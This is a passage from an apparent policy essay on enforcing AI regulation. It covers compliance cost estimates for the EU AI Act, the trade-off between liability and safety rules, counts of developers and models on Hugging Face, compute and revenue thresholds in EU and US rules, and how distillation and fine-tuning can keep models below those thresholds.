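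Random checks are a poor use of 2,000 assessments. If the regulator knew which 10,000 developers made the riskiest products and assessed only those, each would face a 20% chance of a check. A firm with €200,000 at stake would then face an expected loss of €40,000, which is enough to deter it. But the other 90,000 developers would face no checks, and the regulator would need good information about products it had not yet examined.

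The variable p is the chance that the regulator both checks a firm and recognises the violation. If assessors miss half of the violations in the products they examine, the random regime needs 30,000 assessments instead of 15,000. How often real inspectors miss violations therefore matters as much as how often they visit.

### What compliance costs, and what the 17% figure measures

The €30,000 in the example is close to the best-known cost estimate for the EU's AI Act. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, worked out for the European Commission what it would cost to meet five planned requirements for high-risk AI systems. They took as their reference a hypothetical AI product that cost €170,000 to develop, and estimated the annual cost of each requirement:

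- training data: €2,763
- documents and record-keeping: €4,390
- information for users: €3,627
- human oversight: €7,764
- robustness and accuracy: €10,733

The estimated total is €29,277, or 17% of €170,000. It covers about 343 hours of administrative work at €32 an hour, plus extra staff, data and security testing.

The 17% figure compares a yearly compliance cost with a one-off development cost, for one imaginary product of average size. For a product that needed the same compliance work, the figure would be 59% if it cost €50,000 to develop and 0.6% if it cost €5 million. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) instead cites the 17% as the share of an AI system's total expense that compliance could take up.

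Mueller went further in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, saying the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS, the think tank that led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably multiplied the 17% by all European AI investment. The main requirements applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. In education, for example, the 2021 proposal covered systems that assess students or determine who gets access to education, so it might well not have covered a homework tutor. The full 17% also applied only to firms that weren't already doing any of the required work. Renda and colleagues expected existing practice and learning to cut the cost by about 36% by 2025, to roughly €18,700.

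CEPS is right about the €31 billion, but another figure in the same study is much worse for small firms. A company without a quality management system, meaning written procedures for controlling how it designs, tests and documents its products, would have to pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out of the official impact assessment on the grounds that most companies making AI systems already had such a system, so including it would be "misleading". A medical-device manufacturer may already have one, but a team of three people who have just downloaded a model is unlikely to.

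Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that the cost would take 40% of the profits of a firm with a turnover of €10 million and a 10% margin. This figure matches the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance, so it describes the first year. Maintenance alone would take about 7% in later years. But such a firm is much larger than most of the developers a general certification rule would have to reach.

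Later estimates are higher. *Making digital regulation work* estimates that following the Act's technical standards would cost small and medium-sized firms about €200,000 a year or more. It counts some 35 planned standards, each of which could take six to twelve months to implement. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article critical of the Act, estimates that a company of 50 people with a high-risk product would spend €320,000 to €600,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year after that. These figures come from people who want the rules relaxed or delayed, and like those in the 2021 study, they are forecasts, not records of what firms have spent.

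Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* reports an industry association's estimate of about €3.3 billion a year. Renda and colleagues gave exactly this amount as their upper estimate for the global AI industry in 2025, so it may well be the same figure rather than new evidence.

The following table shows the first-year results of the worked example using the 2021 estimates. The fines are based on an assumed 2% chance of detection, and the last column is for a firm with €200,000 to lose.

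| What the firm must pay for | Cost, c | Fine needed at p = 2% | p needed if A = €200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five requirements, after the 36% reduction | €18,700 | €0.9 million | 9% |
| Five requirements, in full | €29,277 | €1.5 million | 15% |
| Five requirements and an outside examination of the product | €46,000–52,000 | €2.3–2.6 million | 23–26% |
| A new quality management system alone | €264,000–401,000 | €13–20 million | No p is high enough |

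The outside examination in the third row is third-party certification of a single product, which Renda and colleagues estimated would cost €16,800 to €23,000. They warned that qualified certifiers were extremely scarce, so the price could be much higher in the early years. Their totals exclude outside lawyers and consultants, because the need for them depends on a company's size and existing expertise. A small firm without a lawyer on staff is likely to need them most.

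### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm

Much of this work takes about the same time whether a product has a thousand users or a million. A compliance cost of €30,000 comes to €30 per family if the tutor has 1,000 paying families, and three cents per family if it has a million.

At the large end of the industry, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's proposed rules for general-purpose models. It assumed five full-time staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, and a second outside evaluation after the model had failed the first. Even so, compliance came to between 0.07% and 1.34% of the capital cost of building the model, a minor expense for a frontier laboratory.

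The worked example leaves out a third option, which is to close down. Suppose the tutor earns a profit of €20,000 a year before compliance costs. If the firm complies, it loses €10,000 a year. If it ignores the rule and faces a 2% chance of losing everything, it expects to make €16,000. More inspections can make breaking the rule unattractive, but complying would still lose money, so successful enforcement would close the firm rather than make its tutor safer. Whether that is a good result depends on how dangerous the tutor was. The cost estimates don't help much here because, as the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out, the EU study only totalled the costs, and a total cannot show whether small firms bear a disproportionate share.

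### Rules before sale and liability after harm

Governments could also let everyone sell freely and make developers pay for any harm they cause. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that decide between this and safety rules:

- whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk
- whether the parties could pay for the harm
- whether anyone would sue them
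- how much each system costs to run

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), models these factors. Under liability, a careless party expects to pay the chance of an accident, times the chance of a lawsuit, times the smaller of the harm and the party's assets. A regulator avoids the problems of unfiled lawsuits and insufficient assets by requiring a certain level of care in advance. But because the regulator cannot see how dangerous each party is, it sets the same standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous.

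In Shavell's numerical example, the harm a party would cause in an accident ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. The best uniform rule requires every party to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone works better than this rule if each party has $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, but the rule works better if each has $60,000 and victims sue half the time. The best policy often combines the two, so that the regulator sets a lower minimum and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous parties to take more care. The best minimum is $70 in the $80,000 case, but in the $60,000 case it remains $86.12 and adding liability brings no improvement.

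Small AI developers look much more like the second case. They have few assets, and the victims of a bad AI product may not know what caused their problem. A child who falls behind in mathematics could have a bad AI tutor, a bad teacher or no interest in the subject. Both problems are reasons to have rules that apply before sale.

However, Shavell assumes that parties must meet the standard before they can engage in the activity, and says in a footnote that imperfect enforcement would not change the analysis in any essential way. That seems reasonable if only a few firms evade the rule. But when most firms could evade it, the regulator has to deter them with a fine for selling without a certificate, and a firm's assets limit that fine just as they limit damages. A rule before sale therefore avoids the judgment-proof problem only if something actually stops uncertified products from reaching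 customers.

Certification has one big practical advantage, which is that officials can quickly detect a missing certificate. Assessing whether an AI tutor is safe might take thirty days, while checking whether it has a certificate might take a few minutes. If an official could look up twenty products a day, about 23 officials could check 100,000 listed products every year. The chance of detecting a missing certificate would then be close to 100%, even though the regulator could do no more full assessments than before. Officials could also order a product off the market, which works even against a firm with no money. The slow work of assessing safety would shift to the certifiers, who would have to do it honestly. If makers could certify their own products, the quick check would show only that they had signed a form.

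The drawback is that every harmless product needs a certificate too. Shavell notes that the legal system incurs costs only when someone has suffered harm, while regulation incurs them whether or not anyone is harmed. At the 2021 prices, outside examinations for 100,000 AI products would cost €1.7 billion to €2.3 billion.

### Insurance, minimum assets and prison

Several other remedies address the judgment-proof problem directly. A government could require developers to carry liability insurance, so that premiums reflect the harm they might do. Developers have little reason to buy it voluntarily. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 in assets who bought full coverage would spend seven-tenths of the premium insuring losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

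Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can see how careful the customer is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, the customer no longer has even the $30,000 at stake and may take less care than before. Verifying that three people properly tested their AI tutor after changing its instructions last night would be much harder for an insurer than verifying that a factory has sprinklers.

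A government could instead require every developer to hold a minimum amount of money, which is a simple but crude rule. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but so rarely that the expected loss is only about $100,000. A requirement to hold $2 million would shut out operators who could easily pay for the expected harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, treats the exclusion of people with few assets as a drawback of both remedies. In AI, a minimum asset requirement would exclude many of the students, hobbyists and new firms that the 2026 proposals aim to protect.

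Prison deters people who have no money to lose, and Becker thought the state needed it or a similar punishment where the harm exceeded an offender's resources. But prison is expensive, and few legislatures would want to jail a student for publishing an uncertified AI homework tutor. The threat of prison also does little to deter a developer who lives in another country and never visits the one enforcing the rule.

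### Developers who are hard to find

A regulator can sample only from developers it knows about. Matthew Scherer's 2016 article, which proposed a certification agency, describes four features of AI development that make this difficult. It is *discreet*, because it needs little visible infrastructure. It is *diffuse*, because people working on the same component may live far apart. It is *discrete*, because different people may build components at different times without coordinating, and someone else may combine them later. It is *opaque*, because a maker can keep the inner workings secret and outsiders may be unable to reconstruct them.

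Each feature weakens the condition for compliance. Discreetness makes the regulator less likely to check a developer, and opacity makes a check less likely to find anything. Diffuseness and discreteness make it unclear who should pay the fine. If the tutor's bad advice comes from an interaction between a Chinese base model, an anonymous volunteer's fine-tuning and the firm's own instructions, each contributor can blame the others.

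Scherer's description still fits fine-tuning and application-building very well. It fits frontier models less well, because training one now takes data centres that nobody could hide. This is one reason so many proposals concentrate on those data centres.

Hidden developers also give visible ones a reason to hide. Suppose half of the 100,000 developers register, and the regulator chooses all 2,000 of its yearly assessments from the register. A registered firm then has a 4% chance of being checked each year, while an unregistered firm has none. A developer with something to hide would stay off the register, and even a careful one might, to avoid the paperwork. The regulator therefore needs to enforce registration itself, or offer some benefit that unregistered developers cannot get.

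### Making a third party responsible

Shavell's list of remedies also includes making another party liable, if that party has money at stake and can control the person who might cause harm. Employers, for example, can be liable for harm their employees cause. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman developed a broader version in a 1986 article on "gatekeepers", private parties who can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. An accountant who refuses to sign false accounts is a gatekeeper, and an app store that refuses to list an uncertified AI tutor could be one too.

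Gatekeepers reduce the number of parties the regulator has to monitor. If the 100,000 developers in the worked example reach their customers through ten hosts, the regulator can spend 200 assessments on each host. If a tenth of a host's listings lack a valid certificate, a random sample of 200 will contain about twenty of them, enough to prove that the host is not checking. The host can also afford a fine of €1.5 million.

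Kraakman argued that relying on gatekeepers makes sense only if ordinary penalties fail to deter serious misconduct and the gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to stop it. They must also be able to stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has, and the law must be able to induce them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Small AI developers plausibly meet the requirement that ordinary penalties fail, at least where the harm is serious. The reliability requirement is harder to meet, because a developer rejected by one host can go to a laxer one or sell from its own website. This may not matter much if most customers look in only two or three places, since an AI tutor that parents cannot find will not harm many children. It matters a great deal for a dangerous open-weight model, because the few people who want to misuse it will search more widely.

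How much a host must spend to detect violations depends on what the law requires it to check. It can look up a certificate number at little expense, but judging whether an AI tutor responds safely to a suicidal child costs much more. A host that must judge safety itself will also tend to reject too many products. It might earn a few hundred euros a year from a small developer but risk a million-euro fine for listing a bad product, so it would sensibly refuse anything that looked unusual.

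### Persuasion before punishment

Becker's condition applies to a single encounter in which the regulator can only fine the firm. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, describes a longer relationship in which the regulator begins with advice and persuasion. If the firm doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up an "enforcement pyramid" to warnings, then fines, then prosecution, and finally the suspension or loss of a licence. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

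Starting with advice and keeping severe penalties in reserve has two advantages. Many violations come from ignorance or incompetence, and advice is a cheaper remedy for these than a lawsuit. Treating every mistake as a crime can also make well-meaning firms defensive, so that they hide problems they would otherwise report. The severe penalties still matter because they give firms a reason to take the advice seriously.

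Escalating enforcement suits ten large laboratories well, because they have compliance departments, talk to officials regularly, and expect to be operating next year. But escalation requires the regulator to come back. With 2,000 random assessments a year among 100,000 developers, a firm will be inspected about once every fifty years, and most AI start-ups will not last five years. A firm that knows it is unlikely to be inspected again can accept the friendly first warning, promise to improve, and do nothing.

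Responsive regulation can still help with small firms if the regulator targets repeat checks at those that have failed before. For example, it could spend half of its assessments on random checks and half on firms that failed the year before. A first failure would then have little immediate consequence for a firm, but would greatly increase its chance of a check and a real penalty the next year. This requires the regulator to recognise a returning firm, and a developer can change an account name much more easily than a factory can change its address.

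### Firms that comply without fear of a fine

Deterrence alone would not make the tutoring firm comply at a 2% chance of detection, but many firms follow rules that nobody is likely to enforce against them. Some do it out of habit, or because the people who run them would be ashamed not to. The 36% reduction in the 2021 study partly reflects this, since it allows for work that firms would do without any new law. For example, a competent developer tests its product for accuracy anyway, because customers dislike wrong answers. Only the extra cost of complying counts in the condition.

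Customers can supply much of the missing incentive. In the worked example, breaking the rule saves the firm €30,000 and costs it €4,000 in expected penalties, so the firm gains €26,000. If a certificate adds more than €26,000 a year to its profit, the firm will comply without more inspections. This may easily be true for a firm that wants to sell its tutor to schools, if schools insist on certificates, but it probably isn't for one that sells to individual parents for €5 a month.

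A certificate can itself give firms a reason to take care. Without one, a careful firm cannot easily prove to parents that its AI tutor is safer than a careless rival's, so it cannot charge more for the extra care. A trustworthy certificate lets buyers tell the two apart. This only works for harms that buyers care about. Parents want a tutor that is safe for their own child, but people who buy a model to write fraudulent emails do not mind that it harms others.

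Reputation is similarly limited, because it restrains a firm that is publicly known and expects to stay in business but has little effect on an anonymous developer who can upload the same model the next day under another name. The informal reasons for complying are therefore weakest among the developers a regulator would most like to find, and mainly influence firms it could find anyway.

A developer who has never heard of the rule will not be deterred by it, whatever the probability of being caught (p) or the size of the fine (F). With a hundred thousand developers, many of them individuals, a clear explanation on the website where they upload their models might increase compliance more than another thousand inspections would.

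### Cheaper inspections

The number of assessments a regulator can make depends on what one assessment costs, and that cost could fall. Becker argued that better police technology, such as fingerprinting and computers, lowers the cost of convicting offenders and so reduces the need for severe punishments. The equivalent in AI regulation is software that checks compliance automatically.

Marino and Lane think such software is inevitable because AI systems have become too complex, and change too often, for people to check by hand. They propose a program with two parts. An "Inspector" would take in information about an AI system and report which legal requirements it fails. A "Mechanic" would then fix the failures, for example by correcting a dataset or retraining part of a model, and call the Inspector again, repeating both steps until the system passed.

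Even modest automation could change the result of the worked example. If it let the same staff make 15,000 assessments instead of 2,000, p would rise from 2% to 15%, enough to deter a firm with €200,000 to lose. Software could also make compliance cheaper for developers. If it cut the cost from €30,000 to below €4,000, the original 2% chance of a check would be enough. A cheap tool for developers may therefore be as useful as a large inspectorate, and it would keep more small firms in business.

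Marino and Lane provide design goals and a plan for measuring progress towards them, but not a working system. Their most important requirement is that the Inspector should rarely pass a system that breaks the rules, because nobody will fix a violation it misses. To do this, the Inspector needs complete and current information on everything the law covers, including the training data, human oversight arrangements and the system's intended use. Much of that information is not visible in the finished product. They expect the amount of data needed for the EU's AI Act alone to be enormous.

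The information also has to be true. In the simplest arrangement the developer supplies it, and a developer who would skip certification might also lie to a program. Marino and Lane call for ways to verify such information, sometimes without direct access to the data, and describe this as an open problem. Until someone solves it, automated checks will be most reliable where the regulator can test a product from the outside, as any customer could. For example, a program could ask every homework tutor on the market ten thousand questions and flag the tutors that give dangerous answers.

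## Counts of developers and models, and what size thresholds leave out

The hundred thousand developers in the worked example are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real number. The closest thing to a census covers Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports 3,030,698 model repositories, 1,028,533 datasets and 1,461,709 "Spaces", which host applications and demonstrations. These counts include every public repository created up to 2 September 2026 that was listed by the site's programming interface.

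### Repositories, products and developers

A repository is a folder of files with a public address. It may hold a finished model, a copy of someone else's model in another format, or an abandoned experiment. The researchers could not retrieve a description page for about a third of the model repositories, so an official who opened one of these might not learn what the model was for.

The number of models falls sharply when researchers count only those that people use. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 2,669,509 model repositories in February 2026. They removed those less than 180 days old, which left 1.9 million. They then removed those smaller than 300 mebibytes, because small repositories often contain no model file, which left 967,002. Only 66,909 of these had at least two "likes". The filters made sense for a study of popularity, but a regulator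 could not safely copy them, because a model can do harm even if it is less than 180 days old or has no likes.

Between that count and the one in September, the site gained about 1,900 model repositories a day. The regulator in the worked example, which can do 2,000 assessments a year, would need about a year to assess the repositories added in one day.

Neither study counted developers, and one developer can own many repositories. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has published more than 460 models in its Qwen family, for example, according to Fortune (2026). But many products have no repository. The census would miss the homework tutor if the firm kept its fine-tuned model on a private server and sold the app from its own website. It would also miss an app that rents a closed model from OpenAI. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives another partial count,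 reporting that GitHub, a site for sharing software, had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. A hundred thousand developers is therefore a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude, but the true figure could easily be several times higher.

### Downloads and derivatives

Few people use most repositories, so a regulator might hope to ignore them. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 models, out of 1.88 million then on the site, accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. The 2,875 models that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week accounted for 49.6%.

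Other counts show even more concentration. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Hugging Face data in which about 200 models account for nearly half of downloads. In Hugging Face's analysis of 2026 activity, summarised in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. On a site with three million models, that is about 45,000 models. At thirty working days each, assessing them all once would occupy about 6,000 assessors for a year. That is far fewer than the whole site would need, but still a very large inspectorate.

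Downloads are also a poor guide to risk, because someone who wants to misuse a model needs to download it only once. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that automated software tests and bots inflate the numbers, especially for small models, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts as one download. Some traffic also goes through other sites, such as ModelScope. Of the about two million models covered in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), the most downloaded was a detector of pornographic images.

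Starting from the base models is a more promising way to reduce the work. In its August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 repositories derived from Qwen models and 82,506 derived from Google's. The third-largest source is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in forms that are easier to run or fine-tune. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, claims more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's number, perhaps because it also counts those on other sites.

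A regulator that thoroughly tested the main Qwen and Google models would learn something about the more than 230,000 models built on them, but not what the makers of those models had changed. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that fine-tunes, merges and other derivatives mostly go untracked. They cite a study that documented 146 derivatives of one family of Meta's Llama models, whereas Hugging Face's figures imply about 32,000 Llama repositories of all kinds.

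Many of the people behind these models would also be hard to locate. According to Hugging Face (2026), individual users and distributed organisations with no clear geographic base account for about half of all downloads. A regulator would often not know which country's authorities to ask for help.

### The thresholds, and how many developers they cover

Lawmakers have mostly avoided having to regulate so many developers and models by covering only large developers. The table gives the main cut-offs and rough estimates of how many developers exceed each one.

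| Rule or proposal | Compute or capability test | Money test | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | None | 12 in mid-2025, more now |
| California's SB 53, duties for large developers | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million in annual revenue | About 5–10 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Similar to California |
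| Illinois's SB 315, audit duty | Frontier models | Large developers only | Similar to California |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or $1 billion in annual AI research spending | About 10 |
| Hassabis's standards body | Benchmark scores, not yet chosen | None | Unknown until someone sets the scores |

The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a presumption, and the Commission may also designate a model below it, according to the Commission's guidelines as published by PPC Land (2025). The Commission treats a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose and has lighter documentation duties, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

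Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the two tests in California's SB 53, passed in 2025, as a way to reach the largest developers without burdening smaller ones. The bill originally set the revenue test at $100 million, but legislators raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly's analysis. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. New York and Illinois then adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York revenue figure, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits.

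The estimate for the EU is based on a list by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Epoch reviewed releases from companies known to have enough hardware, then searched public leaderboards and the most downloaded large models for developers it might have missed. It found 33 models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, from twelve developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Most of these developers would also pass Anthropic's money test, though a start-up such as Inflection probably would not.

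That list stops in mid-2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens more models to cross the EU line within months. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that line by the end of 2028. The twelve developers averaged just under three models each, and at that ratio the forecast implies roughly 40 to 110 developers. The true number will probably be lower, because the same large companies release new models every year.

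Far fewer models have reached California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The first that Epoch AI identified was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. At the same ratio of models to developers, 30 models would come from about eleven developers, and the revenue test would exclude any small ones. Brookings also concludes that SB 53 applies to "only a handful of actors".

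Brookings adds that some observers worry about a sharp cut-off, because companies could stop training just short of 10²⁶ FLOP or arrange their business to stay below $500 million. An outsider would struggle to detect that a company had stopped just short of the compute threshold. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, and in tests on models with known compute these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI could not confidently say whether another 22 models were above or below the EU threshold. A regulator therefore needs the developer's own training records, which it can demand from a company with offices and lawyers but can hardly demand from an anonymous account.

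### Falling costs and the "meek models" argument

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that dangerous capabilities need a lot of compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that this will become less true, and that models trained on small budgets will eventually perform nearly as well as the best ones.

Their argument starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs:

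L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. C is the compute used in training, in FLOP. More compute cannot bring the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

Hardware delivers about 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute about 2.8 times as effective. Any developer with a constant budget can therefore use nearly four times as much effective compute every year. A rich developer also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year.

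If both developers begin with $1,000, the rich one pulls ahead at first. On these numbers, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little more than three years, when the rich developer is spending about $70,000 on a model. After ten years it is spending about $340 million, but the gap has fallen to about 0.09. After twenty years the gap is about 0.01, because the rich developer's loss has almost reached the floor while the poor developer's is still falling toward it.

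A small gap in loss between models might still mean a large gap in what they can do. Gundlach and colleagues argue that scores on a common knowledge test follow loss along an S-shaped curve, so these scores eventually converge too. They find that the better model's advantage lasts longer on tasks with several steps, because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a twenty-step task 82% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it only 36% of the time. This matters a great deal for today's AI agents, which work through much longer tasks.

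The argument also depends on the assumption that models learn by imitating a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain what happens when models learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, and leading developers now rely heavily on these methods. The rich developer may also keep an advantage in contests, such as attacking and defending a computer network, where a slightly better model can win most of the time. The poor developer gets the full benefit of better algorithms only if the large laboratories don't keep them secret.

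The researchers' evidence from real models is mixed. Models that are cheap to run have quickly approached the best ones on one benchmark. But when they used model size as a rough substitute for training cost, the results were inconclusive, and the gap may have been growing.

I doubt that small developers will soon match the large laboratories. But a regulator worried about pathogens needs to know only when a given dangerous capability will become cheap, and the two shared trends are enough to estimate that, however fast the frontier advances. If they continue, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in about three and a half years and $1,000 in a little over eight. A capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Anthropic chose a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for its own framework, a tenth of California's figure, but the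 lower threshold would keep such a capability covered for only those two extra years.

### Other ways to stay below a threshold

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Raza and colleagues give the example of DistilBERT, which kept about 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an older language model, and ran faster. A student can fall below a threshold that its teacher exceeded, unless the rule counts the teacher's compute as well. The student's developer doesn't need to own the teacher, since it can collect answers from a rival's model over the internet. Anthropic wants large developers to watch for such copying and report it. The reports would alert the government, but they would not turn a small company that did the copying into a covered developer.

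Models can also perform better by using more compute on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that this compute is interchangeable with training compute, so that a developer can halve the training compute, double the compute per answer and get the same performance. If so, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁶ by using ten times as much compute per answer. That would be far too expensive for a free chatbot with millions of users, but one person with one dangerous question could afford it. This substitution must stop working at some point, because extra compute per answer cannot supply facts the model never learned. Still, a threshold based only on training compute does not count performance gained this way.

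Fine-tuning needs the least compute. Raza and colleagues assume that a derivative of Llama 3 takes between 1 and 500 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 7.7 million hours for the original training. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that SB 53 counts later modifications towards a model's total training compute, which raises the same question about small fine-tuners as the FRONTIER Act does. SB 53's revenue test at least exempts them from the duties of large developers.

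Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Gomes objects that people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model with far less compute than the guidelines count as significant. The most worrying modifications are therefore among the least likely to trigger any duty. Özcan and colleagues report that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and that standard tests often fail to show the damage. Our tutoring firm could weaken a model this way by fine-tuning it on several thousand school exercises, without ever finding out.

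### How far open-weight models lag behind

Small developers don't have to train a strong model if they can download one. How soon they can do so depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues cited a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the lag was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. They wrote that the Chinese company DeepSeek had since narrowed the gap, while Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and are some months behind the best closed ones.

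A lag of some months between closed and open-weight models gives a regulator little time. Suppose a standards body examines a closed model in January and finds that it could help an amateur make a weapon, but that its safeguards prevent this. If an open-weight model has the same ability by September, those safeguards have kept it from amateurs for eight months. Laboratories can still use that time to design defences, and governments can use it to prepare. Gundlach and colleagues call the period in which only large developers have a capability a "governance window".

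These models are also getting cheaper to run. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. He notes that training costs have not fallen nearly as fast, so most small developers and poorer countries will keep adapting other people's models.

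### Models from abroad

The models that developers adapt are increasingly Chinese. Longpre and colleagues found that in the twelve months to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads of models less than a year old, and American developers for 15.8%. Over the whole period since 2020, the Chinese share was 6.3% and the American share 27.5%.

American companies also use Chinese open-weight models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on this, which The Record describes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Start-ups and large companies adopt the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Adopters include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later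 would take years.

This weakens any American certification scheme based on the size of the original developer. Alibaba would easily exceed a $500 million revenue threshold, but American officials would struggle to make a company in China hand over its training records. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that the only reason Hassabis gives foreign companies to submit their models is access to the US market. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States.

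The House report's remedies mostly target users. It recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. This is more practical than trying to regulate Alibaba from Washington, because federal contractors are easy to locate and have government business to lose. But a model's nationality is little guide to its safety, and the restrictions would still allow an American base model with its safeguards removed.

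### Whether thresholds are worth keeping

There is a good case for thresholds despite these gaps. Few examiners can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and unfamiliar dangers are most likely to appear first in the newest and largest models. The companies that train these models are also few, rich and easy to find. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises governments to keep updating the numbers and, if necessary, what they measure.

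A fixed compute threshold is hard to update because it fails in two opposite ways. As spending grows, it covers more models, including many that are no longer remarkable. As algorithms improve, models with dangerous capabilities fall below it. Raising the threshold solves the first problem but makes the second worse. Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Bertuzzi reports that the Commission had not committed to changing its own threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

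Of these two options, coping with more models looks better, because there are still few enough to manage. At thirty working days each, even GovAI's upper forecast of 306 models would occupy only about 42 assessors for a year. Thorough tests for catastrophic risks may well take several times longer, but a few hundred assessors is not too much to ask of governments or an industry with these revenues. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's main threshold. A regulator could briefly screen models of that size for dangerous capabilities and save the long examinations for those that show signs of them. A shortage of assessors therefore justifies some threshold, but not one as high as California's.

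A lower compute threshold would still miss products like the homework tutor, whose risks depend more on their use than on their size. To cover such products, regulators would have to select them by use, as the EU does with its high-risk categories, and then find their makers among the many developers that no census has counted.

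## Experiments and covert tests on auditors, inspectors and certifiers

Once a regulator has found a developer, someone has to examine the product and report honestly on it. Economists have measured how often auditors miss or hide violations, and what makes them report more accurately. Most of this evidence comes from factories, and the most detailed study took place in the Indian state of Gujarat.

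### When factories choose and pay their auditors

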